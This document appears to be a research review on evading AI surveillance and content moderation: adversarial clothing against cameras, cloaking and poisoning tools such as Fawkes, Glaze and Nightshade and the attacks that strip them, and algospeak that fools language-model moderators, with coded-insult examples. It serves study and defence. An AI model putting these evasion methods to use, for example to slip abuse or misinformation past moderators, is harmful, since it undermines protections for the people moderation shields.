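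Three weeks later, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described Donut Media's trials of the Yaris in more detail and showed a narrower result. With no wrap, the camera was more than 90% confident that it was filming a vehicle. According to Swearingen, it saves a photo only at 75% or above. With the bodywork wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too. This defeated a commercial product, but nobody could safely drive to a protest with the windows covered. The 75% rule also suggests that a pattern can affect what is recorded, since a Flock camera that doesn't detect a car may keep no photo of it.

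Weckert made his shirt in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. Their software analyses behaviour and can detect, for example, someone lying on the ground. In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) calls it a "behaviour scanner" that sorts what passers-by do into normal and suspicious. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera that Weckert had set up with the object-detection software YOLO. The software drew a box labelled "PERSON" around Koebler. The box vanished when Koebler held up the shirt and returned when Koebler took it away. Weckert doesn't know whether the shirt works at Kottbusser Tor, because the police won't say which software they use. He plans to make a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

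### How well have people tested these tools?

In 2020, people could hardly hide from AI cameras at all. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on hats, clothes, patches and glasses that could defeat person detection or face recognition. Two papers had physically tested their designs on one person each, four had used three, five, five and ten people, and one gave no number. The paper by Sharif's team, which used three people, was the only one to report its subjects' race. Many of the subjects were the researchers themselves or their colleagues.

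None of the seven papers discussed consent or ethics board approval, and only one considered whether the test might hurt anybody. Several had tested their patterns mainly on stored images, although some of the papers warned that results on images differ from results on people. Even so, the press had celebrated an "invisibility cloak" and an "invisible mask", each tested on only one wearer. Activists hoping to use such techniques in high-risk situations had already approached several members of Albert's team.

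The 2026 projects repeat some of these faults. Swearingen's crowdfunding campaign sells clothes, but his 31.7 million digital tests are weak evidence of how a hoodie behaves on a moving body, and the physical test that made the news involved a car. According to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, the campaign asked for $5,000 and had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August. According to its notes, detecting a person and recognising a face are also different problems. Dezeen wrote that AI video systems cannot detect Weckert's shirt, but Weckert claims only that it works on YOLO.

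Two independent tests give a better idea. For Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist in Paris walked past a popular home security camera wearing products from several makers. All the garments from one company, and all four products from another, got past it. A pair of infrared-blocking glasses did not, though they did stop an iPhone from recognising its owner. The journalist then tested the garments against a model that detects the body's pose. None of them defeated it, because none hid the position of her limbs. The test was small, with one camera and one wearer, but it shows that a garment can beat one kind of software and be useless against another.

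Petrelli and colleagues' study is much larger. They asked six product designers how they would avoid recognition, mocked up 50 of the designers' ideas and turned the most promising into seven disguises. Then 39 people walked towards a camera, first bare-faced and then in each disguise. They wore each electronic disguise twice, once switched on and once off. An ethics committee had approved the plan, and participants signed consent forms and could refuse any disguise. The researchers ran the 429 video clips through 54 combinations of open-source programs in 2023, and through three more recent models in 2024. The table gives the percentage of the software's answers that were right, for whichever combination did best.

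| Disguise | 22 white participants, 2023 → 2024 | 9 Indian participants, 2023 → 2024 | 8 Nigerian participants, 2023 → 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 → 100 | 89 → 100 | 88 → 100 |
| Snood with crosses | 48 → 95 | 56 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| Snood with blobs | 33 → 90 | 33 → 89 | 25 → 50 |
| Snood with lines | 18 → 76 | 33 → 100 | 25 → 62 |
| Goggles | 40 → 68 | 44 → 89 | 43 → 38 |
| Hat that lights the face | 55 → 45 | 78 → 100 | 75 → 88 |

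In 2023 the snoods worked well. A year later they had lost most of their effect on white and Indian participants, even though nobody had trained the newer models on these snoods. Researchers built the best of those models to handle poor lighting and awkward angles. Better software did not defeat every disguise, as the lit hat still worked for white wearers.

These figures are only a rough guide. The researchers picked the best software for each disguise after seeing the results, but a police force has to choose one system in advance. Their database contained only 39 people, and identifying the right person gets harder as a database grows. In a group of eight, each person accounts for about 12 percentage points. On the other hand, the team used open-source programs to keep the participants' faces private, and acknowledges that commercial products perform better.

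The differences between groups also support the complaint about narrow testing. In 2023 the lit hat protected white wearers far better than Nigerian ones, so a team that had tested it only on white colleagues would have misled everyone else. The effect of ordinary accessories also varies by group. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Keep the beard* describes tests in which Amazon's face recognition could identify people in sunglasses unless they were East Asian.

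### What can go wrong for a protester?

Suppose a woman relies on a patterned hoodie at a demonstration instead of staying at home or covering her face. If the hoodie fails, the camera gives no sign that it has matched her, and she may find out only when the police arrive. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries about this kind of reliance and calls such clothing mostly "security theater". He points out that even a garment that passed a serious test might stop working with the next version of the software. Schneier also co-wrote the 2020 paper on the politics of adversarial machine learning, so his criticism doesn't come from a belief that protesters shouldn't hide.

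Updated software can also expose her after the event. Petrelli and colleagues' newer models recognised people in videos where the older ones had failed, and the police could likewise run newer models on stored footage of a march. To keep her safe, the hoodie would have to defeat every system that anyone might run on the footage for as long as the footage exists. A mask protects her for longer because it leaves software less of the face to work with, although the snoods show that a partial covering may leave enough to recognise her.

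The pattern can also make its wearer easier for people to follow. Carscoops remarked that Donut Media's Yaris would stand out among a million cars, and a police officer can describe a hoodie covered in green and pink blobs over the radio. The wearer's phone may reveal her location whatever she wears.

A disguise that works can shift the risk onto someone else. When Petrelli and colleagues' software failed to recognise a disguised white participant, it often matched them to someone else in the database. It picked one bearded Indian man about 950 times, compared with 55 times when the white participants were bare-faced. There were ten disguised walks for every bare-faced one, so the rate per walk less than doubled. But on a real watchlist, each of those errors could send officers to an innocent man.

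*Ethical Testing in the Real World* therefore asks researchers to test on people of different races, genders, heights and weights, especially those the authorities watch most, and to state the limits of their results prominently. Albert and colleagues admit that better evasion tools would also help people running from the law. They accept this because they doubt that states need so much surveillance, and because they give more weight to individuals' control over their own lives. A reader who trusts the police more could accept all their criticisms of the testing and still not want the tools to improve.

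### Does evasion provoke more surveillance?

The 2020 paper on the politics of the field warns of an arms race between a state and its dissidents. Albert and colleagues set it out in four steps:

1. A state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest, and the protesters put on masks.
2. The state adopts methods that recognise partly covered faces, and the protesters turn to adversarial clothing.
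3. The state hardens its software with a toolkit from Baidu, a Chinese technology company, and the protesters wear adversarial glasses.
4. The state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

They concede that this may seem "speculative and far-fetched", but it illustrates how a series of defences, each of which looks like routine security work, could leave protesters under more invasive surveillance than before.

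Protesters wore masks in Hong Kong, and software learned to recognise masked faces. But Reuter (2026), in *Künstler verwirrt KI-Überwachung mit Hypnose-Shirt*, traces that improvement to the Covid pandemic, when face recognition at first struggled with masks and then got steadily better at them. Millions of people were wearing masks on medical advice, so developers would have had to deal with them even if no protesters had worn them.

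There is little sign that protesters are switching to adversarial clothing. One of the sellers in Mozilla's review had made 3,400 sales in six years, some of them of unrelated products. Switching would not make much sense either, because clothing that hides a body from a person detector may leave the face visible to a face recogniser. Protesters would do better to keep their masks on. As for the hardening in step three, Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet because he expects camera companies to train against them, but no company seems to have announced that it has trained against such patterns.

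Plate readers are the closest match to step four. Flock promotes a "Vehicle Fingerprint" that lets officers search for a car by its decals, bumper stickers, roof rack or temporary tag when they don't have the full plate. They can also look for vehicles that appear to travel together. A driver who put Jordan's pattern on her plate would still leave all these details in view, and a psychedelic wrap would make her car even easier to pick out. However, *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026) notes that this description comes from a 2024 company presentation. Flock was selling the feature before Jordan or Swearingen had shown anyone their patterns, and it also has an ordinary use, since detectives often have only a partial plate.

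Adding further kinds of evidence is also standard engineering advice. RAND, a US research organisation, recommends combining data from different sensors to reduce the risk from adversarial attacks on military systems. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras already do something similar, taking account of a car's wheels and heat as well as its shape. That helps explain why wrapping the bodywork was not enough.

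So surveillance has escalated much as in the scenario, but mostly for reasons other than evasion. There is little evidence that evasion provoked the escalation, and the strongest involves legal responses, such as Hong Kong's mask ban, or officers on the street, such as those who stopped the man in Romford. Some people have got past some cameras, but there is no good evidence that this has reduced surveillance, and no study shows a police force scaling back because of it. Reuter argues that only laws that ban or sharply restrict the technology will reduce surveillance.

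Weckert wants the shirt to make Berliners ask how far they should trust a surveillance system that a piece of cloth can switch off. He doesn't present it as a way to escape the police, and says it doesn't guarantee anonymity. Opponents of the cameras will take a successful demonstration as a reason to remove them, but the police could take it as a reason to buy better ones.

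## Do altered photos and artworks protect the people who use them?

People cloak a photo or an artwork by altering it before they post it, whereas a patterned shirt has to fool a camera during filming. Viewers see little or no difference in the cloaked picture, but a model that trains on it learns something false. Cloaking gives photos little lasting protection against face recognition, because a company can wait until its software improves. It protects artworks somewhat better, though a determined copyist can usually get round it.

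### Disguising a face

Face search tools such as Clearview AI's depend on scraped photos. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, present a free program that makes such photos misleading. A face recogniser converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that pictures with similar features show the same person. Suppose Alice wants to post a holiday photo. Fawkes takes a photo of somebody who looks very unlike her and searches for a faint change that moves the features of Alice's photo towards that person's:

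$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

Here *x* is Alice's photo, δ is the change, *x*ₜ is the other person's photo, and Φ (phi) is a program that extracts features. Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and ρ (rho) is the limit on how visible the change may be. If a company scrapes the altered photo and trains a recogniser on it, the recogniser links Alice's name to features she doesn't have. When a street camera later films her real face, the recogniser finds no match under her name and identifies her as somebody else. Fawkes is therefore a form of poisoning, and Alice doesn't have to wear anything.

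Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected users at least 95% of the time. They also tested it on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, using 82 photos of one team member. The strongest version of the cloak succeeded every time, but a weaker version failed completely against Face++. In another test, against a recogniser they had made unusually robust, protection fell to 64%. Users would also have to cloak nearly all their photos, because the protection rate dropped below 39% when more than 15% were unaltered. That is difficult when friends, employers and newspapers also post photos of them.

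In January 2021, another team released LowKey, a tool that works on the same principle. *LowKey* (2021) reports that the tool was highly effective against commercial services but warns that it doesn't always work and that specially built systems may bypass it.

### Disguising a style

An image generator makes pictures from written descriptions. Anyone can take an open-weight generator, train it a little further on about 20 pictures by one artist, and use it to produce new work in her style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same Chicago laboratory as Fawkes, reports that this takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The team's program, also called Glaze, searches in the same way as Fawkes, but replaces the stranger's photo with a copy of the artist's own picture redone in another style. The team, called the Glaze Project, gives the example of a realistic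 charcoal portrait that a model might treat as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock.

In tests by Shan and colleagues, artists judged that mimicry had failed in 93% of cases when Glaze protected the work, compared with 5% when the work was unprotected. With Glaze, the figure was still 87% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, and at least 85% after various attempts to remove the cloak. The artists counted an ugly imitation as a success for Glaze, even if the style was recognisable.

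Nightshade, another tool from the team, disrupts a generator's ability to depict ordinary things. Scientific American explains that training on a few hundred treated pictures can make a model mistake a cat for a dog or a hat for a cake. Glaze is meant to stop someone from copying one artist, whereas Nightshade makes it risky for a company to scrape pictures without permission. *Nightshade* (2023) suggests that such tools could encourage companies to negotiate licences.

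### The company can adapt later

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that no tool like Fawkes can protect a face for long. Once a company has copied an altered photo, the person who posted it cannot change that copy, but the company can keep changing how it trains its recogniser. The alteration, or cloak, has to defeat every recogniser anyone builds while the person still resembles the photo, because a single one that works is enough to identify them. If a cloak had an 80% chance of surviving each year's new software, it would have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving ten years.

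Alice can't fix this by switching to a better cloak, because the company can ignore her new photos and keep using the old ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore deny that there is an arms race. They contrast cloaked photos with disguises worn in front of a camera, which the wearer can change after the software changes (although a new disguise doesn't help her with stored footage).

The researchers tested the argument on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They cast one celebrity at a time as Alice, 20 in all, and cloaked every photo of that person from which the recogniser would learn. An ordinary recogniser misidentified 8% of new photos of unprotected people and 55% to 77% of new photos of cloaked people, depending on the tool. So the tools worked against a company that took no countermeasures.

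Next, the researchers simulated a company that knew about the tools. They used Fawkes and LowKey, which anyone could run, to alter photos of half the celebrities, and trained the recogniser to treat the original and altered versions of each photo as the same person. The recogniser's error rate was then no higher for users with altered photos than for everyone else.

They also tested a company that knows nothing about cloaks and simply installs newer software:

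| Tool | Recognisers it fooled | Recognisers it failed to fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Only the one it was built against | All the others |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | The one it was built against, every time, and several older ones | MagFace (March 2021) and one based on OpenAI's CLIP (January 2021) |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the standard ones, including MagFace | The one based on CLIP |

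The second version of Fawkes failed against a recogniser that had come out a month earlier. It also couldn't protect people who had already used the first version. When half of a user's photos carried the old cloak and half the new one, the recogniser that Fawkes 1.0 had beaten every time made errors on only 6% of new photos.

The researchers built the CLIP recogniser themselves and knew of no company using one, and they tested it on neatly cropped celebrity portraits, which are easier to match than snapshots. But the tests also favoured the user by assuming that she had cloaked all her photos. A single unaltered photo could greatly reduce her protection, and most people already have unaltered photos online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can restrain this kind of face recognition.

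A cloak can draw attention to its user. The team trained a detector that found 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. They warn that police might target people who had tried to hide. If the test contained equal numbers of cloaked and ordinary photos, and only one photo in 1,000 on the web is cloaked, the detector would flag about two ordinary photos for every cloaked one. A company could discard all the flagged photos with little loss, but police who treated a flag as grounds for suspicion would usually be wrong.

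### Is a style easier to protect than a face?

The Chicago team had expected face cloaks to keep pace with recognisers, but by 2023 it was writing that Glaze would not remain effective for ever. When it tried Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' training method on Glaze, artists still rated the protection successful at least 88% of the time. Shan and colleagues say Glaze withstood the method better than face cloaks did because the models produce different things. Weakening a cloak slightly may be enough for a recogniser to give the right name again, but a weakened cloak can still spoil the style of the whole picture that a generator produces.

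Artists also keep making new work. More than 40% of those with art already online expected to increase the number of their pictures there by over 25% within a year, and 81% said their style had changed during their career. Unlike her face, an artist's style can change, so she can protect her next style with a better tool.

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues nevertheless found Glaze much weaker than its makers had reported. They tested it and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. For each artist, they trained one generator on 18 unprotected pictures and others on protected versions, some of which they had first cleaned with widely available software. People hired online then compared the imitations for style and quality. They would prefer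 the imitation made from protected pictures 50% of the time if a tool gave no protection, and close to 0% of the time if it worked perfectly.

With the best cleaning method, the median was above 40% for each tool. Even with no cleaning, it was 30% for Glaze, while the makers' own results implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues attribute this gap to small differences in the training software, which artists can't control. The results varied widely between artists, and none of the tools let artists check how well they were protected.

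A figure of 40% still leaves some protection. The judges were not artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, but this matters less than it might seem because an artist's customers often aren't artists either. When the researchers let a copyist pick the best of four cleaned versions, the chosen version beat the imitations of unprotected work, but this compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt.

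The Glaze Project confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0, but replied that cleaning also damages the art. The best method covers a picture in random noise and has a program fill in the gaps, which removes some of the artist's detail along with the cloak. Textured work and faces lose the most detail, while flat colours, as in cartoons, are easier to clean. The team released version 2.1 to resist the attack, but it could not help pictures that people had already downloaded.

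A year later, *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for detecting and removing the perturbations. Because the protection tools are public, anyone can make thousands of pairs of original and treated pictures. LightShed learns from such pairs what the perturbation looks like and subtracts it. It detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and did not flag any clean ones. It also works on Glaze, and one model can recognise the perturbations of several tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) takes this as evidence that the perturbations follow regular patterns, so it explores less regular ones.

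Cleaning a treated picture harms the artist because it makes the picture usable again. Detection alone would not harm an artist who wants companies to leave her work alone, since a company that detected the treatment and discarded the picture would be doing what she asked. Cleaning has also become easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image-editing models are enough to defeat the protections, without the pairs of original and treated pictures that LightShed needs for training. In 2026, Glaze may still hinder someone who trains a generator on downloaded pictures without cleaning them, but it is unlikely to stop anyone who cleans them first.

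### Does breaking a weak shield disarm its users?

Research that breaks Glaze helps the owner of an image generator in the same way that training on scarves helps a police force with a camera. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both the 2021 paper on faces and the 2024 paper on art. He also published "Why I Attack", an essay about the motives for this kind of research. Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* dates the essay to June 2024, the same month the attack on Glaze became public.

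Hönig and colleagues defend publishing their cleaning methods. The methods used techniques older than the protective tools, so copyists may have been getting past the tools from the start. An artist who trusts a weak tool may publish work she would otherwise have kept offline. The researchers also told the tools' makers about the weaknesses before publishing. In ordinary software security, such a warning gives a company time to repair its product before attackers learn of the flaw, but repairing a protective tool protects only images uploaded afterwards.

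Hönig and colleagues wrote that insecure tools *may* leave artists worse off than caution would have, and they asked for other kinds of protection. The Glaze Project summarised their message more strongly, as "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all", and rejected it. The project compares its tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes beat them. The comparison is only partly right, because an updated virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, while an updated Glaze can't protect copies of an artwork that other people have already saved.

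The disagreement depends largely on what an artist would do without the tool. In the Chicago team's survey, more than 95% of artists posted their work online. About half of these expected to reduce or remove it because of AI, and 55% of that group thought that doing so would significantly affect their careers. An artist who must show her work to find customers is better off with weak protection than with none, if she can accept slight damage to the picture. A published attack may weaken her protection, but an artist who posts only because she trusts the tool needs the warning it provides.

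The case for publishing is stronger for faces than for artworks. A dissident who relies on Fawkes may post photos that let the police identify her years later. She can often choose not to post them, and a mistake may lead to prison rather than a lost commission. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note more generally that privacy-conscious people may upload photos only because they believe the cloak works.

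It is unclear whether warnings change what artists do. Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next* reported that demand for Glaze was rising sharply as news of the attack spread, and that artists were waiting weeks or months to access its web version. They had other reasons to want Glaze, such as Meta's announcement that it was training AI on users' photos. Some may have known about the weakness and decided that any obstacle was worth having. Nobody seems to have measured how many copyists learned from the published attack.

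Researchers can warn artists without giving everyone a working tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put their code online, while the LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research. The Glaze Project rebuilt the 2024 attack from its description, and the rebuilt version produced poorer pictures than the original code, which suggests that withholding code makes some difference. Publishing the results promptly and restricting the code therefore seems the better policy, though it helps less as ordinary editing models become able to do the same job.

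Foerster's team hopes its attack will lead to stronger tools. The University of Cambridge quotes a co-author, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who calls it "a chance to co-evolve defenses". Stronger tools could help artists with their future work, but they can't help Alice if the company already has her photos.

### Which protective tools are ready?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks for Good*, 2026) review five kinds of protection for pictures: filters against face recognition, changes that make pictures useless for training, safeguards against AI editing and imitation, puzzles that keep bots out of websites (CAPTCHAs), and hidden marks that help owners trace their pictures. They call the picture's owner the "protector" and whoever runs the unwanted system the "adversary". Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had followed the usual convention and called Alice the "attacker", though they remarked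 that the company was the one that wanted to breach her privacy.

The survey grades evidence by whether a method has worked in the laboratory, against outside systems such as commercial services, or in sustained use. It finds little evidence beyond controlled tests. Researchers have tested most methods only against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

Glaze is well advanced by these grades. Its makers tested it successfully on a commercial mimicry service, and artists have used it since 2023. According to the University of Cambridge, Glaze and Nightshade together have been downloaded almost nine million times. The survey grades adaptability separately because a popular tool can still fail against someone who adapts to it.

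Photo filters are further from dependable use. The survey lists 31 methods that add faint noise to a photo or change how a face in it looks. All but two have to run on the user's own device before she uploads a photo, so they don't protect her in pictures her friends post. Only three are designed to mislead models that interpret both images and text, as many chatbots now do. The other 28 target conventional face recognition.

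The argument about adapting later doesn't apply to CAPTCHAs, because a website can replace a puzzle as soon as bots learn to solve it. CAPTCHAs are therefore more likely than cloaks to stay useful, but they protect websites and can't protect a picture once somebody has copied it. A hidden mark, like a cloak, stays in the published copy, and somebody may later find a way to remove it.

### Protection in groups

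Some of these methods work better when many people take part. Nightshade needs a few hundred treated pictures to corrupt one concept in a model, which a community of artists can supply more easily than one person. Groups can also use the protective optimization technologies that Bogdan Kulynych and colleagues proposed for countering a system from outside. In 2023 Moritz Hardt and colleagues developed a theory of algorithmic collective action, in which a group agrees on a rule for altering its data so that a model learns a pattern the group has chosen.

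Even when many people alter their images, a company that notices the pattern can adapt later by trying to filter it out. For faces, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think even a perfect cloak used collectively would come too late for most people, because a company could use only photos from before the first cloaking tools appeared.

People can also hold "data strikes", in which they jointly withhold their data from a company to put pressure on it (Smart, 2021, *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*). A future model can't clean a picture that was never posted, but an artist who joins such a strike also hides her work from customers. Smart also describes the Dazzle Club, whose members walked through London in make-up designed to confuse face recognition. Their real purpose was to protest against police use of the technology, which they could do even if the make-up didn't work.

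## Who disguises their words to get past content moderation?

Sex educators, rape survivors, Chinese users avoiding political filters and people who post racist insults all disguise their words online, and they use much the same methods. They do it to get past the software that social media platforms use to remove posts or show them to fewer people. This coded wording is known as algospeak. Unlike a cloaked photo, a disguised word looks different from the original, so readers have to work out what it means.

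### How can people read what software misses?

The simplest filters check for words on a list, so changing a letter or two defeats them. A filter that blocks "sex" will miss "seggs", a common spelling on TikTok. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so Chinese writers can replace a blocked word with one that sounds the same. A writer may also replace a word with an emoji or use an allusion, an ordinary word with a second meaning that the audience already knows. For example, some vaccine opponents called vaccinated people "swimmers".

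Platforms now also use language models, which can often recognise a respelling because misspellings are common in their training data. Allusions are harder to detect. Nothing about the word "swimmers" marks it as code to a model or reader that hasn't seen it used that way before, and a reader may think the post is about swimming.

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, study this trade-off. They define algospeak as a way of communicating in which people deliberately alter the form of what they say, so that their audience can still recover the meaning but fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it. The best amount of disguise is then

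$$d^*=\arg\max_{d\ge 0}\; U(d)\,\big(1-D(d)\big)$$

Here *d* is the amount of disguise, *U* is the share of the audience that understands the message, and *D* is the probability that the software flags it. "Arg max" means the value of *d* that makes the product largest. Suppose everyone understands the plain message but the software catches it 95% of the time, so the product is 0.05. With some disguise, 90% of readers might understand the message and the software might catch it 40% of the time, which gives 0.54. With heavy disguise, the figures might be 20% and 5%, and the product falls to 0.19.

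The formula works equally well for a sex educator and a fraudster. Even so, the paper's assumptions describe the speaker as a "malicious actor".

To test the trade-off, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, a subject they chose partly because its algospeak is well documented. They altered one to five important words in each, using seven kinds of disguise, which produced 700 sentences. Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation, as a moderator would, and tried to reconstruct the original words, as a reader would. The table gives the results for one model, GPT-4o-mini. The fractions come from curves fitted to the data.

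| Disguise | Altered words at which the model missed half the misinformation | Altered words at which it failed to recover half the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Code word | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Respelling that makes another real word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviation | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spelling | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling that makes no real word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

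Code words hid the misinformation best but were among the hardest disguises to read. The model recovered a single code word only 40% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for code words, which still puts them ahead of every other disguise.) Respellings that made no real word stayed readable but hid little. The model still flagged over 80% of the sentences after five of them.

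The study's main weakness is that it used no human readers. People who belong to a community know its code words, so they would understand far more than these figures suggest. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold depends on what the speaker and audience already share, and that they still need to test people.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle disguises words on TikTok when it covers subjects such as drug policy and extremism. *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* quotes its audience development manager, Erika Marzano, as saying that the team mostly uses symbols, numbers and asterisks. The team avoids code words because they can be specific to one language or group. In January 2023 the actor Julia Fox misread a TikTok post in which "mascara" was part of a coded account of sexual assault, and many people criticised her reply. Document Journal (2023) pointed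 out that Fox is autistic and that such codes can be particularly hard on neurodivergent people.

### Educators, survivors and political speakers

Pinch, Suenzo and colleagues (2025), in *It feels incongruent to talk about reducing shame*, interviewed 15 sex education professionals who post on social media. The educators misspelled words, replaced them with codes or avoided them, and disliked doing so. Isabella wanted to reduce shame about sex and found it incongruous to have to spell "sex" as "seggs". Anvi said that viewers had mocked her, saying she couldn't spell the subject she taught. She spent two or three months replying to every such comment.

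Disguising words may not always be necessary. Kabát, Prostináková Hossová and colleagues, in *Fooled by the Algorithm*, looked at the 50 most recent Instagram posts from each of nine sex education accounts. According to Rewire News Group, they found no statistically significant drop in likes or shares when posts used plain words. But any post that Instagram had removed would have been missing from the sample, so the study can't show that plain wording is safe.

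Survivors of sexual violence are in a similar position. *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape* (2025), a researcher's blog post, discusses a survey of why people disguise words on TikTok. Respondents did so mostly on subjects they believed the platform moderates, though some, particularly Black users, also saw it as a chance to be creative with language. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined how TikTok moderates content about sexual violence in four languages. Its report *Off-limits* (2025) concludes that TikTok removes graphic material inconsistently and may also be unintentionally marginalising victims and survivors.

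During the fighting of May 2021, Palestinians and their supporters disguised their posts by leaving the dots off Arabic letters, because they believed that Facebook was suppressing the posts. Many Arabic letters differ only in their dots, but readers can usually work out the words from context. News outlets reported the practice at the time, but there seems to be little evidence of how many posts it kept from being suppressed.

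In China, people who disguise their words may be avoiding a platform's own rules, the state's, or both. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* covers more than 200,000 film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels, most of which are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Zhao notes that creators alter their captions to suit moderation as they perceive it, and that moderation and censorship overlap in Chinese online spaces. An altered caption therefore doesn't show whose rules its writer had in mind.

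### Eating disorders and abuse

Some online communities present anorexia and bulimia as reasonable ways to live. In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The university's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports that users largely gave up the banned terms and invented new spellings, an average of 40 for each of the 17 moderated terms. Posts with the new spellings got 15% to 30% more likes and comments, and they mentioned self-harm and suicidal thoughts more often than posts by the wider community of people with eating disorders.

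The university's headline that banning words "makes it worse" may be wrong, because the most committed members may simply have been the ones who switched to the new spellings. There is better evidence that the spellings kept changing. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that spelling variation became more frequent over time.

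Disguised hashtags don't always signal harmful content, though. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues (2024) collected 14,816 TikTok posts about body image, dieting and eating disorders and identified ten coded hashtags. The videos they watched under the five most common tags often offered recovery tips and other supportive messages, but many under another tag glorified eating disorders. TikTok had blocked searches for the correctly spelled hashtag for eating disorder recovery, so people who wanted to help had a reason to misspell it.

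People also use these methods to insult others or to reach children. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes how players on the online game platform alter swear words and other language to get past its chat filter. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from teenagers' feeds on Douyin and its rival Kwai. At least 11% contained coded terms in their titles, captions or speech.

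### Two tests of disguised insults in Chinese

*ToxiCloakCN* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether software can still recognise an insult when it is disguised. It uses 4,582 sentences about race, gender, LGBTQ+ people and regional origin, half of them offensive, from an existing set of Chinese forum posts. A program replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence with others that sound the same or similar, and produced a second version with emoji.

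The researchers scored each detector with F1, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of flagged posts that really are offensive, and recall (*R*) is the share of offensive posts that the detector flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Xiao and colleagues calculated separate scores for offensive and inoffensive sentences and averaged them. A perfect score is 1. A word-list filter's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003 when sound-alikes replaced the originals. The score of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, fell only from 0.796 to 0.727 with sound-alikes and to 0.754 with emoji.

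They then tried adding pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin sounds in Latin letters. A word and its sound-alike have similar pinyin, so this might have helped the models spot the disguise. GPT-4o's score on the sentences with sound-alikes rose from 0.727 to 0.741, which contradicts their conclusion that pinyin made every model worse. Its score on the undisguised sentences fell from 0.796 to 0.763.

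A year later, another team objected that a program's disguises are simpler than the ones people invent. Guo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Pronunciation*, collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social network, and called the collection PCR-ToxiCN. Half are offensive. The comments contain four kinds of sound-based disguise:

- In 352 comments, the writer used a different Chinese character, as in a phrase that means "boiling stuff" and sounds like "worthless trash".
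- In 87, the writer used Latin letters, often initials.
- In 32, the writer used numbers. "88", pronounced "ba ba", stands for "bye-bye".
- In 29, the writer combined these methods. "Full price 40,000" sounds like "whole family dead".

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 0.672. GPT-4o scored 0.597 and missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments, but wrongly flagged only six inoffensive ones. Guo and colleagues did not test the same comments in plain wording, so we can't tell from these scores how much the disguises reduced detection. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from 2024, which averaged two classes.

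Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its score to 0.533. In one example, the model analysed the literal meaning of a comment, "This building is sheltered from the wind", which sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy". Adding pinyin raised its score to 0.651. Guo and colleagues say this recovers much of the lost accuracy, but GPT-4o still missed half of the offensive comments.

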